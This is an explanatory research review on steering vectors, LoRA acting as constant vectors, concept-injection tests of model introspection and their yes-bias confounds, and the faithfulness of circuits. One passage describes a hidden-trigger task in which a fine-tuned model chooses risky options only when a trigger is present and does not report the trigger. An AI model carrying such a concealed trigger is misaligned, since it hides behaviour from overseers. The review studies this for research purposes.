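The penultimate-layer vector raised Qwen's score further, from 14.3 to 36.9 with sampling. This vector passes through one more layer, made up of attention followed by an MLP, so it can do more than shift logits directly. Finding out which part matters requires knowing what attention does to a constant vector.

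Let $\alpha_j$ be a head's weight on position $j$, $\mathbf{x}_j$ the vector there, and $W_V$ the value matrix, which transforms that vector into the value that the head copies. If we add the same vector $\mathbf{s}$ to the value input at every position, the head's weighted sum becomes

$$\sum_j \alpha_j(\mathbf{x}_j+\mathbf{s})W_V = \sum_j \alpha_j\mathbf{x}_jW_V + \mathbf{s}W_V\sum_j\alpha_j = \sum_j \alpha_j\mathbf{x}_jW_V + \mathbf{s}W_V ,$$

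because the weights sum to 1. The head then multiplies the result by its output matrix $W_O$, so it adds $\mathbf{s}W_VW_O$ to the residual stream wherever it attends. The heads that rest on the first token behaved differently: the size of their push varied with their attention, because only one position supplied the constant.

The derivation ignores the normalisation before attention, which divides each position's vector by its own scale. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the constant contributes 2 in some direction at each. Without normalisation, the total is 2 whether the attention weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.1 and 0.9. If normalisation halves the constant at the second position, the totals are 1.7 and 1.1, so the contribution depends on where the head attends.

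Sinii and colleagues tested how the penultimate-layer vector takes effect by adding it at different points in Qwen's last layer. When they added it after the whole layer, the score was close to that of the last-layer vector. When they added it after attention but before the MLP, it kept over half of its gain in score. Adding it to the query or key input of any single head made little difference, but adding it to the value input of one head recovered the rest of the gain. According to the derivation, that head supplies a roughly fixed vector, which the MLP then processes.

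A new vector trained to be added between attention and the MLP scored 38.8, so the gain doesn't require any change in where the heads attend. In Llama, skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. A vector trained after attention scored 19.9, about the same as the penultimate vector's 20.1.

Adding the same vector to an MLP's input can change its output by different amounts, depending on the original input. For example, if a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, adding 2 to an input of −3 leaves the output at zero, while adding 2 to an input of 0.5 raises the output by 2. The same vector can therefore promote different tokens depending on the text so far.

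In Qwen, the penultimate vector still promoted "To" at the start. It also favoured words about process, such as "calculations" where the model would otherwise have written "solution", and symbols that start a new line or a comment in Python code. Sinii and colleagues suggest that these words and symbols make the model less likely to end too early and more likely to reason in code. They tested how much "To" contributes to accuracy, but they only give examples of the others.

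### What "To" leaves unexplained

Full training raised Qwen's average by 29.5 points with sampling and 21.2 with greedy decoding. The "To" prefix raised it by 10–11 points, so the first token accounts for about a third of the full gain with sampling and about half with greedy decoding. The rest might come from better choices later in the solution, better calculation, or less random output. Randomness matters a good deal, since switching the original model from sampling to greedy decoding raised its score by 10.5 points.

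Vectors at other layers seem to work differently from the last-layer vector. The best one, at layer 16, scored 40.1 with sampling, achieving 87% of the gain from full training. Sinii and colleagues measured the average shift that each vector produced at the end of the network. The shifts from all layers but the last had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, but only about 0.21 with the shift from the last-layer vector. A push toward "To" is therefore unlikely to be the main effect of the stronger vectors.

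Comparing models with and without instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, suggests what the rest might be. With a vector at every layer, the average for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.0 to 36.4, but its instruction-tuned version rose only from 35.8 to 38.9. Since the vectors brought the plain model to about the level the tuned one had reached without them, much of their benefit may be something that instruction tuning also provides, such as setting out a solution and finishing with a clearly marked answer. However, instruction tuning can also improve mathematical ability, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

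Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, reproduced this kind of training on other problems and tested whether it needs correct answers. They rewarded each solution for agreeing with the most common answer among the model's 32 to 64 attempts. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.9% before training, 76.7% with vectors trained this way, and 75.5% with vectors trained on the true answers. The vectors also raised accuracy on 4,500 other MATH problems from 46.3% to 70.9%.

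Rewards based on a model's own answers can make it give its most common answer more reliably, though they can't supply mathematical facts that it never produces. Since the most common answer is often right, accuracy rises. Majority voting without any training brought Qwen2.5-7B to 73.4%. But in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, voting reached 65.5% and the trained vectors reached 79.5%, so the vectors did more than reproduce the majority vote.

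True answers did help when Vakada and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, which then scored 87.9% instead of 77.0%. The gain could be new skill, but the model might also have memorised answers, because they trained and tested it on the same 500 problems. Testing the fully trained models on the 4,500 other problems would separate these possibilities.

Vakada and colleagues also trained vectors on questions about images and sound, and some of the resulting gains had little to do with reasoning. On questions about diagrams, the scoring program found an answer in the output more often. On an audio test, one type of question about counting speech sounds made up 15.3% of the test but supplied about two-thirds of the gain. On a visual mathematics test, the trained model answered 0 to all 49 questions about age differences. This is a clear example of a push toward a particular answer,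 though it changed the total by only one question.

### Fine-tuning that acts like an added vector

Ordinary fine-tuning can also end up adding nearly the same vector on every prompt. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the usual method for fine-tuning with less compute, adds a trained low-rank matrix $\Delta W$ to some of the model's weight matrices. For an input $\mathbf{z}$, this adds $\Delta W\mathbf{z}$ to the original matrix's output, so the addition can vary with the text.

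In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a fine-tuned model draws conclusions that its training text never states. In one case, they trained a model on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then tested whether it could identify the city as Tokyo. In another, they trained a model to pick the risky option in many situations, without saying which option was risky, and the model then described itself as risky.

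In one experiment, researchers used LoRA to fine-tune one layer of Gemma 3 12B for each task, then recorded the vectors LoRA added at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors nearly all lay along the same line. The comparison ignored the vectors' lengths and signs, so it doesn't show that LoRA added a constant vector. It would give the same result if LoRA added a vector on one prompt and subtracted it on another.

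Two further tests support the idea. In the first, Wang and colleagues took the common direction from LoRA, gave it a fixed length and added it to the original model, which reproduced some of the generalisation. On a task about identifying hidden functions, these vectors matched LoRA in early layers but varied more and generalised worse. In the second, the team trained steering vectors from scratch, and these did at least as well as LoRA on every task except one with a hidden trigger.

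Their explanation is that the model already represents a concept such as risk, and many of its circuits use that representation. Activating the representation helps with the training examples and also changes how the model describes itself. The vector for safe choices fits this account, since its top tokens include "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The top tokens for the Tokyo vector have no evident connection with the city.

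The account has limits. For the city and function tasks, the experiments added the trained vectors only at the code names, so each vector was fixed but where it was applied depended on the text. These vectors also differed between training runs and from the obvious candidate, the activation for the real concept minus the activation for its code name.

In the hidden-trigger task, the model should choose the risky option only when the trigger is present. Neither LoRA nor a trained vector made the model report that it had such a trigger. But adding a vector at the last token of every prompt did make the model follow the rule, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples.

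This is possible because a constant in a head's query doesn't pass through unchanged as a constant in its values does. If $\mathbf{q}$ is the query, $\mathbf{r}$ the part that the steering vector adds to it, and $\mathbf{k}_j$ the key at position $j$, the attention score becomes

$$(\mathbf{q}+\mathbf{r})\cdot\mathbf{k}_j = \mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j + \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j .$$

The added term depends on the text at position $j$. If $\mathbf{r}$ points toward the trigger's key, the head attends to the trigger when it is present and can retrieve information that favours the risky option. When Wang and colleagues restored the original queries at the last token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary, but it shows why a fixed vector may have different effects on different prompts.

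### A test on 18 language models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested the idea of a constant vector on 18 language models and 26 benchmarks. They split what LoRA adds into its average over a task's inputs and a remainder that varies between inputs. This is like the split between output bias and input-dependent contribution, but inside the model. They then ran the model with only one part and measured how much of LoRA's gain remained.

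| Benchmarks | Average only | Average removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits, such as answering in a given language | 88% | 33% |
| 3 simple transformations, such as copying the input | 92% | 57% |
| 2 arbitrary codes (a letter cipher and a lookup table) | 74% | 26% |

The two columns can add up to more than 100% because either part alone can produce some of the same gain. On the knowledge and reasoning tasks, two other ways of removing the average kept 84% and 75% of the gain. So the average is usually enough to produce the gain, but it often isn't necessary.

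A control by Gröger and colleagues weakens the evidence from directions alone. On the 17 tasks, the change that a trained LoRA made for each input had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the average change, but a LoRA with random weights already reached 0.84. This is probably because activations for different inputs have a lot in common, so almost any fixed matrix turns them into similar outputs. The same effect may partly explain the near-perfect alignment that Wang and colleagues found. Stronger evidence comes from a vector that Gröger and colleagues trained separately, which had a similarity of 0.64 with the average change from a trained LoRA, compared with 0.06 for a random LoRA.

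Training one constant vector per layer gave an average accuracy of 74.6% on the 17 tasks, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unmodified models. Some of this gain could come from correcting a preference for certain answers. Comparing the vectors with a tuned logit offset for each answer would show how much. In a test on six of the tasks, LoRA kept 83% of its gain when it acted only on the input tokens. This doesn't rule out a push toward certain answers, because the model predicts the first token of its answer at the last input token.

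*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports similar evidence from image generators. In its experiments, a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage over fixed vectors that imitated the effect of reinforcement learning. These vectors raised the score on one automatic measure of image quality by 1.4 points, while random vectors of the same length, which controlled for the size of the push, lowered it by 4.7.

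The results on arbitrary codes suggest that a steering vector can do more than amplify what a model already has. A model can't know from earlier training which letter a new cipher substitutes for another, yet models with constant vectors trained on these codes answered as well as models trained with LoRA. The models could already use a substitution table, and the vectors supplied the table. A gain from a constant vector therefore doesn't prove that training taught the model nothing new.

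Experiments on OLMo-2-7B at different stages of pretraining give more direct evidence of what a model must already have learned for a constant vector to work. Gröger and colleagues trained the model to answer in each of 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, it could answer in at least 40 of them with LoRA, but in only 7 or 8 with constant vectors. After 105 billion tokens, it could answer in 38 to 41 with constant vectors. For this behaviour, a constant vector was enough only after the model had learned most of what it needed from ordinary text.

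## When a model says it detects a change in its own activations, is it only more inclined to say yes?

This seems to be true of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model. Altering its activations made it more inclined to say "yes" to a question about the alteration, but it became equally more inclined to say "yes" to unrelated questions. In larger models, a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the results, though a bias limited to certain kinds of question might explain some of them.

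### Injecting a concept and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether several Claude models could detect a steering vector for a concept when he added it to their residual stream. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

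A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to notice a thought, and only then named the right concept. The order matters because a model steered toward "bread" writes about bread and could then infer from its own words that something was wrong. When Lindsey injected the vectors about two-thirds of the way through the layers, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

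The absence of false alarms doesn't rule out output bias here, because any push toward "yes" would come from the injected vector, so it would be absent from trials without an injection.

As a control, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions that Claude normally answers "no", and Claude did not answer "yes" more often. He also tried random vectors, which had no effect until their length matched that of a concept vector at four times the usual strength. Even then, Claude reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

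The vector might also have made the model more likely to mention the concept, and claiming to detect it might have been the easiest way to do so. Lindsey tested this by adding an instruction to talk about any concept if the model detected nothing. The success rate was 18% in 50 trials, about the same as before.

### The same shift on every question

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added a concept vector at the tokens of one short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and asked the model to say, YES or NO, whether it had detected an injected thought there. They tried eight layers and five injection strengths, and they report 97.3% detection accuracy with the strongest injection at the first layer.

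Hahami and colleagues then kept the injection but replaced the detection question with factual questions whose right answer is "no", such as whether the Earth is flat. In the setting with 97.3% accuracy, the yes-minus-no margin rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across all 40 settings, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. They conclude that the apparent detection was entirely a general shift in the logits.

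The 97.3% figure is misleading because it can hardly be the share of trials on which the model answered "yes". Without an injection, the margin on the detection question was −3.96, and adding 3.19 raises it only to −0.77. At that margin the answer is still "no", with "yes" at about 32% if these are the only two answers.

Hahami and colleagues call it an accuracy "adjusted" for the model's initial preference, but don't state the scoring rule. They may have counted a trial as correct whenever the injection raised the margin at all. That would fit the early layers, but it is harder to reconcile with the late ones, where the margin fell by about 0.4 on average and the adjusted accuracy stayed close to 50%.

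The two shifts also match more closely than one would expect from a vector that passes through some thirty layers alongside different questions, so an independent replication would be useful. Godet's test on another model, a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters, provides some support. Injection raised the margin about equally on introspective and control questions (cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

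### Questions that a push toward "yes" can't answer

Hahami and colleagues also designed two tests in which "yes" isn't one of the answers. In the first, the model read ten numbered sentences, and the researchers injected a vector into one of them. They prefilled the start of the model's reply to say that it had detected a thought in "SENTENCE", then recorded which number had the highest logit. They injected each of the ten sentences in turn, so a model that always chose the same number would score exactly 10%. The model found the right sentence up to 88% of the time.

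In the second test, the researchers injected two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. The best accuracy was 83%, against 50% for guessing. This result is a little weaker than it looks, because the scoring first subtracted the preference for "1" or "2" that the model had without an injection. A trial could count as correct if the logits moved toward the correct answer, even if the model's top answer stayed the same.

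Both abilities depended on injecting early. The 88% accuracy came from injecting at layer 2 of 32, and accuracy at layer 4 was at most 65% in the reported examples. When the injection was at layer 11 or later, the model did no better than chance at locating the sentence. Hahami and colleagues suggest that an early injection leaves enough layers for attention to carry the signal to the final position and for later layers to turn it into a number.

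These tests rule out a uniform push toward "yes", but a model may be able to pass them with a simple mechanism. When Hahami and colleagues injected one of five sentences at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention to that sentence more than to any other. A model asked for the number of the injected sentence could simply give the number of the one that receives the most attention.

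Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how easy it is to recover the injection's location. They gave a nine-sentence version of the test to OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published its intermediate training stages. They also trained a linear classifier to predict which sentence had received the injection from the model's activations at the position where it answers. The injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation.

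| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model, injection at layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, injection at layer 6 | | 37.7% |

When the network's weights were still random, the classifier reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the classifier's training labels. In other random networks, a classifier located a stronger injection 21.5% of the time from a position 256 tokens after the list.

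An injection therefore leaves a trace that spreads to later positions even in an untrained network. The trained model still has to turn that trace into the right number, and it learned to do so long after the trace became easy to read. But it could do this without any general ability to inspect its own processing. The classifier was also trained on 288 labelled examples, and its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information.

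### How probabilities can hide a uniform push

The best evidence against a simple yes-bias in a mid-sized model comes from *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. So the model could detect the injection only through the keys and values that its attention heads had stored for the earlier text.

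With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. On factual questions with a clear answer, the injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points.

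Probabilities are a poor scale for this comparison, although the contrast looks decisive. The table shows the effect of adding 4 to the yes-minus-no margin of questions with different starting margins.

| "Yes" before | "Yes" after adding 4 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.8% | 31% | 30 |
| 50% | 98% | 48 |
| 99.99% | 99.9998% | 0.01 |

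A push of 4 would explain most of the rise on the detection question. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.001% on questions such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, the same push would raise it by only 0.05 percentage points, well within the reported 0.2. Questions whose answer is "yes" are even less informative, because the probability of "yes" is already close to 100% and can barely rise.

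Lindsey's control has the same weakness, because it counted "yes" answers. Suppose Claude says it detects a thought on 1% of trials without an injection, a rate at which 100 trials could produce none. Adding 3.2 to the log-odds of "yes" would raise that rate to 20%. On a control question where "yes" starts at 0.01%, the same increase would produce one extra "yes" in about 400 answers.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The probability of "yes" on these started at about 50%, so it could rise much further. It moved by at most 8 points, while a push of 4 logits should have moved it by 48. This is good evidence against a uniform push if each question started near 50%, but much weaker evidence if 50% was the average of some questions near 0% and others near 100%.

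Another group consisted of questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Answers to these moved by up to 25.8 points, and with some of the documents they moved more than answers to the detection question did. The researchers suggest that injection may interact with uncertainty. They also plot the changes in the logits, but they use probabilities to argue that the effect is specific to introspection.

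Other results are harder to reconcile with a constant bias towards "yes". When the added document was a poetic text about attention, the model said "yes" 47% of the time without an injection and less often with one, which couldn't happen if the injected vector always made "yes" more likely. Concept vectors also raised "yes" by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 0.24 for random vectors of the same length, although vectors that only biased the model towards "yes" could also have a larger effect than random ones.

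The model could often also identify which concept the researchers had injected. It chose from a numbered list of nine concepts whose order changed between trials, so a preference for one number couldn't help. An intermediate layer near the end of the model carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the right concept, out of a possible 3.17. The results were uneven. In one setup, the model almost always chose "programming" when that was the injected concept, but it also chose it on 43% of all trials.

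The model can identify the concept without recognising that anyone injected it. If a representation of "love" remains in the stored keys and values, it could make the option "love" stand out when the model reads the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and claim only that the model's reports carry information about the injection.

The effect of the prompts is also hard to explain by what the model understood from them. When the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies with and without an injection) from 68% to 84%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection lowered balanced accuracy from 75% to 38%, mainly because the model said "yes" on 97% of the trials without an injection.

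### A push toward "yes" on certain prompts

The ratio of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" avoids this scale problem, because a constant push toward "yes" multiplies it by the same factor on every question. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured this ratio in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, by applying the logit lens to intermediate layers.

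Even when the models denied an injection, the ratio in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as it was without one. On factual questions whose answer was "no", injection left the ratio at or below its usual level in most layers. This contrast is much stronger evidence against a general yes-bias than a count of answers, though the counts were consistent with it. Of the 18 control questions that Qwen normally answered "no", only one got more than 3% "yes" answers under injection. On the two that it normally answered "yes", injection reduced "yes" to about half of the answers.

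The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which Qwen answered "yes" 22.7% of the time. When Qwen reported detecting a thought but named the wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald take such guesses as a sign that the models detect an anomaly without identifying its content.

In further experiments, the injection stopped before the model began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the vector had been injected into the middle or late layers. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. These results suggest that the model often names the right concept because steering makes the word more likely, rather than because it recognised the concept when it reported the injection.

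They don't show that the first step is detection, however. If the injection only made the model more likely to answer "yes" to this kind of question, it would still have to name something, and "apple" would be a natural default. Lederman and Mahowald tested for such a prompt-specific bias by keeping the experiment's format but changing its subject. They injected a vector into Qwen and then asked it whether a researcher had injected a thought into another model, shown only in a transcript. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, but at many layers it answered "yes" as often as it did about itself.

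At the layers where Qwen said "yes" more often about itself, it also sometimes agreed with other absurd claims. With one strong injection, it said on 29% of trials that it had hands it could feel. It also agreed on 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real detection question, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence of some real detection at those layers.

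They had earlier gone further, arguing that Qwen had direct access to its own states because it said "yes" more often when asked about itself than about another model. They became less confident after finding that the question about the other model used a much longer prompt. Qwen also said "yes" much less often when asked about itself with a similarly long prompt. A shorter question about another model raised the rate again, though often not to the level of the question about Qwen itself.

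Even if a model really detects an anomaly, it may not be detecting an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in the usual experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept but the researchers injected nothing. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two kinds of trial.

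Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that changing the prompt also changes the activations, so a model might have access to its states and still be confused about what caused them. This is a fair objection to treating the result as proof that models lack access, but it also means that a correct "yes" in the original experiment is weak evidence that the model can tell an injection from other causes.

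### Removing a push toward "no"

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, which reported an injection on about 39% of trials in their main setup. They first tested whether the successful concept vectors point toward "yes". If a vector raises the margin because it points that way, the opposite vector should lower it by the same amount, so at most one of the two could make the model report an injection. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection, so the effect can't come from a single direction that favours "yes".

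This doesn't rule out an output bias that depends on the size of the disturbance. If Gemma leans toward "no" by default, and any large enough disturbance weakens that tendency, opposite vectors could both lead to "yes". The researchers found a mechanism of roughly this kind. They used transcoders, which are trained to describe an MLP layer's computation in terms of many separate features, and found late features that promote "no". These "gate" features are most active when there is no injection. Earlier features respond to particular injected vectors and suppress the gate features.

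Resetting 200 gate features to the values they have without an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to their injected values on prompts without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The same interventions on the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had almost no effect. Injection therefore seems to make Gemma answer "yes" more by removing a push toward "no" than by adding a push toward "yes".

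Many of the gate features are also active on negative answers in ordinary text, so it matters whether an injection also suppresses them when the model answers other questions. If it suppresses them as much on a question about penguins as on one about the model's own state, the circuit implements a general bias. The case for detection is much stronger if the suppression occurs mainly on questions about the model's own state.

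Comparing models before and after training makes it less likely that concept vectors simply push any model toward "yes". The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and on 39.5–41.7% with one, depending on the strength. Raising the log-odds of "yes" by 1 would have increased 42% to about 67%, so the same kind of concept vectors don't push the base model toward "yes". In OLMo-3.1-32B, detection appeared only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. Training on randomly shuffled preferences didn't produce it.

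This also separates detecting an injection from locating one, which Rubin and colleagues found in a base model. Preference training may teach models to recognise unusual states, or it may teach a firm habit of saying "no" that an injection disrupts. Either would produce few false alarms and some detections.

Macar and colleagues also trained a constant vector to improve detection. They added it to the output of an MLP layer on every trial and trained it on target replies that reported the concept after an injection and otherwise denied that there had been an injection. On 100 concepts left out of training, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives.

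A constant push toward "yes" can raise detection without causing false positives if the injected trials already have much higher margins than the others. The trained vector could therefore have worked mostly by changing the model's criterion for saying yes. Macar and colleagues similarly conclude that the vector mainly makes the model more assertive in its reports, without changing the underlying mechanism.

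The result shows that Gemma's activations already distinguished injected from ordinary trials much better than its answers did. It can't show whether the model detected an anomaly or was pushed toward "yes" on this kind of question, since either would separate the two sets of margins.

### Designs that could settle it

The most useful control would reverse the meaning of "yes". A researcher could ask whether the model's activations are unaltered, so that detecting an injection should move the answer toward "no". The researcher should also ask factual questions with similar starting margins, to rule out general disruption. In this invented example, all three explanations give the same result on the usual detection question.

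| Question | No injection | Push of 3 toward "yes" | General disruption | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Are your activations unaltered? | +5 | +8 | +2 | +2 |
| Factual, answer "no" | −5 | −2 | −2 | −5 |
| Factual, answer "yes" | +5 | +8 | +2 | +5 |

For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the researchers would need to report these margins separately for each question, with the same document in the prompt. The prompt should also correctly identify where the injection is. In Vogel's earlier replication with this model, the margin depended heavily on how the prompt framed the experiment, and if a prompt names the wrong message, "no" may be the correct answer. In their version, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tell the model that a concept has been injected into two particular messages, even on trials without an injection.

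The same measurements would show whether Lindsey's control missed a push toward "yes" in Claude, but only Anthropic can inject vectors into the models he tested. For Qwen3-235B, where a general bias is already unlikely, the more important comparison is between questions about itself and questions about another model, in prompts of the same length and format. For Gemma3-27B, the more important comparison is between the gate features' activity on control questions with and without the trained vector.

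Llama-3.1-8B can locate an injection, but its "yes" answers show no sign of detection, so it needs a different test. Researchers currently tell the model that there is an injection to find. Adding a "none" option and shuffling the labels would test detection and location together without using "yes" or "no". Researchers could also include an oddly worded sentence on some trials and ask which sentence they had altered internally. If the model chose the oddly worded sentence as often as the injected one, it would probably be picking whatever stands out.

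If a model passed all these tests, a general inclination to say "yes" would not be enough to explain its answers. The model would be reporting something about its activations, but it might be using a very simple rule. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be highly accurate even though nothing in it would represent the state as its own or as altered. Only evidence about the mechanism could distinguish that program from one that monitors itself.

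## Can a circuit score well without reproducing how the model decides?

A circuit can almost exactly match a model's average score on a task and still give a different answer on most of the prompts the model gets wrong. Faithfulness, the usual measure of a circuit, is an average, and models make few errors on the tasks researchers choose to study. A circuit that always favours the right answer can therefore score close to 1, or above it.

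### How an average hides errors

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, use the normalised faithfulness introduced earlier, with the average correct-minus-wrong logit difference $\bar m$ as the metric and the fully ablated model ($\emptyset$) as the baseline:

$$F = \frac{\bar m_C - \bar m_\emptyset}{\bar m_M - \bar m_\emptyset}.$$

Suppose $\bar m_\emptyset$ is zero and a model gets 99 prompts right with a logit difference of 4 and one wrong with a difference of −1. Here are three invented circuits for this model.

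| | Difference on the 99 successes | Difference on the error | Average | $F$ | Same answers as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | −1 | 3.95 | 1 | 100 |
| Circuit A | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.01 | 99 |
| Circuit B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.80 | 0.96 | 99 |
| Circuit C | 3 | −1 | 2.96 | 0.75 | 100 |

Circuit C gives the same answer as the model every time but has the lowest faithfulness. Circuit A scores above 1 because it answers correctly in the one case the model gets wrong.

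On the indirect-object task, the right name changes from prompt to prompt, so a circuit like A can't rely on a constant push alone and has to find the name that occurs once. But it can leave out everything that sometimes leads the model to the other name while barely lowering its faithfulness.

Counting how often the circuit and the model agree doesn't solve the problem either. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 225 of 26,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on the other 25,775 prompts (99.1%) but reproduce none of its errors.

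### Agreement on successes and on errors

Zhang and colleagues therefore measure agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. On an error, the circuit agrees with the model only if it gives the same wrong answer. For the indirect-object task, they generated 100,000 test prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 884 wrong. They scored each circuit on all the errors and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right.

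They tested the hand-built circuit of 26 heads and circuits found by three automatic methods. ACDC is the search by Conmy and colleagues, EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning trains a gate on each connection. The table gives the results under mean ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average output.

| Circuit | $F$ | Agreement on successes | Agreement on errors |
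|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuit with the highest faithfulness reproduces the fewest of the model's errors. Choosing at random between the two names would reproduce half of them, so all four circuits do worse than chance. They favour the right name on most of the prompts where the model favours the wrong one.

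The three automatic methods were designed to keep the circuit's next-token probabilities close to the full model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This objective does not explicitly favor right answers. It covers the errors too, but gives them little weight.

The search by Conmy and colleagues deletes a connection if doing so raises the average KL divergence by less than a threshold, here 0.003. Errors made up 135 of the 13,000 prompts used for the search. If deleting a connection raised the divergence by 0.25 on every error and did not change it on the other prompts, the average would rise by only 0.0026, and the search would delete the connection.

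A circuit can also give a different answer from the model on a single prompt and still have a very low KL divergence from it. If the model gives the wrong name a probability of 52% and the right name 48%, a circuit that swaps these two numbers gives the opposite answer, but its KL divergence is only about 0.003.

The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits reproduce them poorly. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters wrongly answered 38.4% of the multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge used for the search. A circuit with 1% of the connections still reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on the indirect-object task, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on successes fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

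### Close calls

The model's errors tend to be close calls, where its top two answers have similar logits, so even a small inaccuracy in a circuit can change the answer. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues tried to pair each error with a success that had the same gap between the top two logits, to within 0.1. They found a match for 805 of the 884 errors on the indirect-object task.

There are only two possible answers, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error must give the right name. We can therefore restate their results as how often each circuit gives the right name on matched prompts, again under mean ablation.

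| Circuit | Right name when the model is right | Right name when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 94.9% | 85.2% |
| ACDC | 91.1% | 88.7% |
| EAP-IG | 81.9% | 57.6% |
| Edge Pruning | 93.0% | 88.9% |

If a circuit contained nothing that decides close cases in the full model, we would expect its two percentages to be about the same. The ACDC circuit's percentages are nearly equal. The EAP-IG circuit follows the model most closely, but it is also by far the largest.

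The main figures depend heavily on the choice of ablation. Zhang and colleagues also tried resampling, which replaces the omitted outputs with those from a prompt that has three different names. This raised the hand-built circuit's agreement on errors from 15.2% to 40.6% but lowered its faithfulness from 0.956 to 0.644.

I wouldn't count this as a better account of the errors. On the matched prompts, the resampled circuit gave the right name 71.3% of the time when the model was right and 60.0% when it was wrong, a gap of 11.3 points, compared with 9.7 under mean ablation. In signal detection terms, resampling mostly moved the criterion. The circuit gave the right name less often in both cases, but its answers tracked the model's only slightly better.

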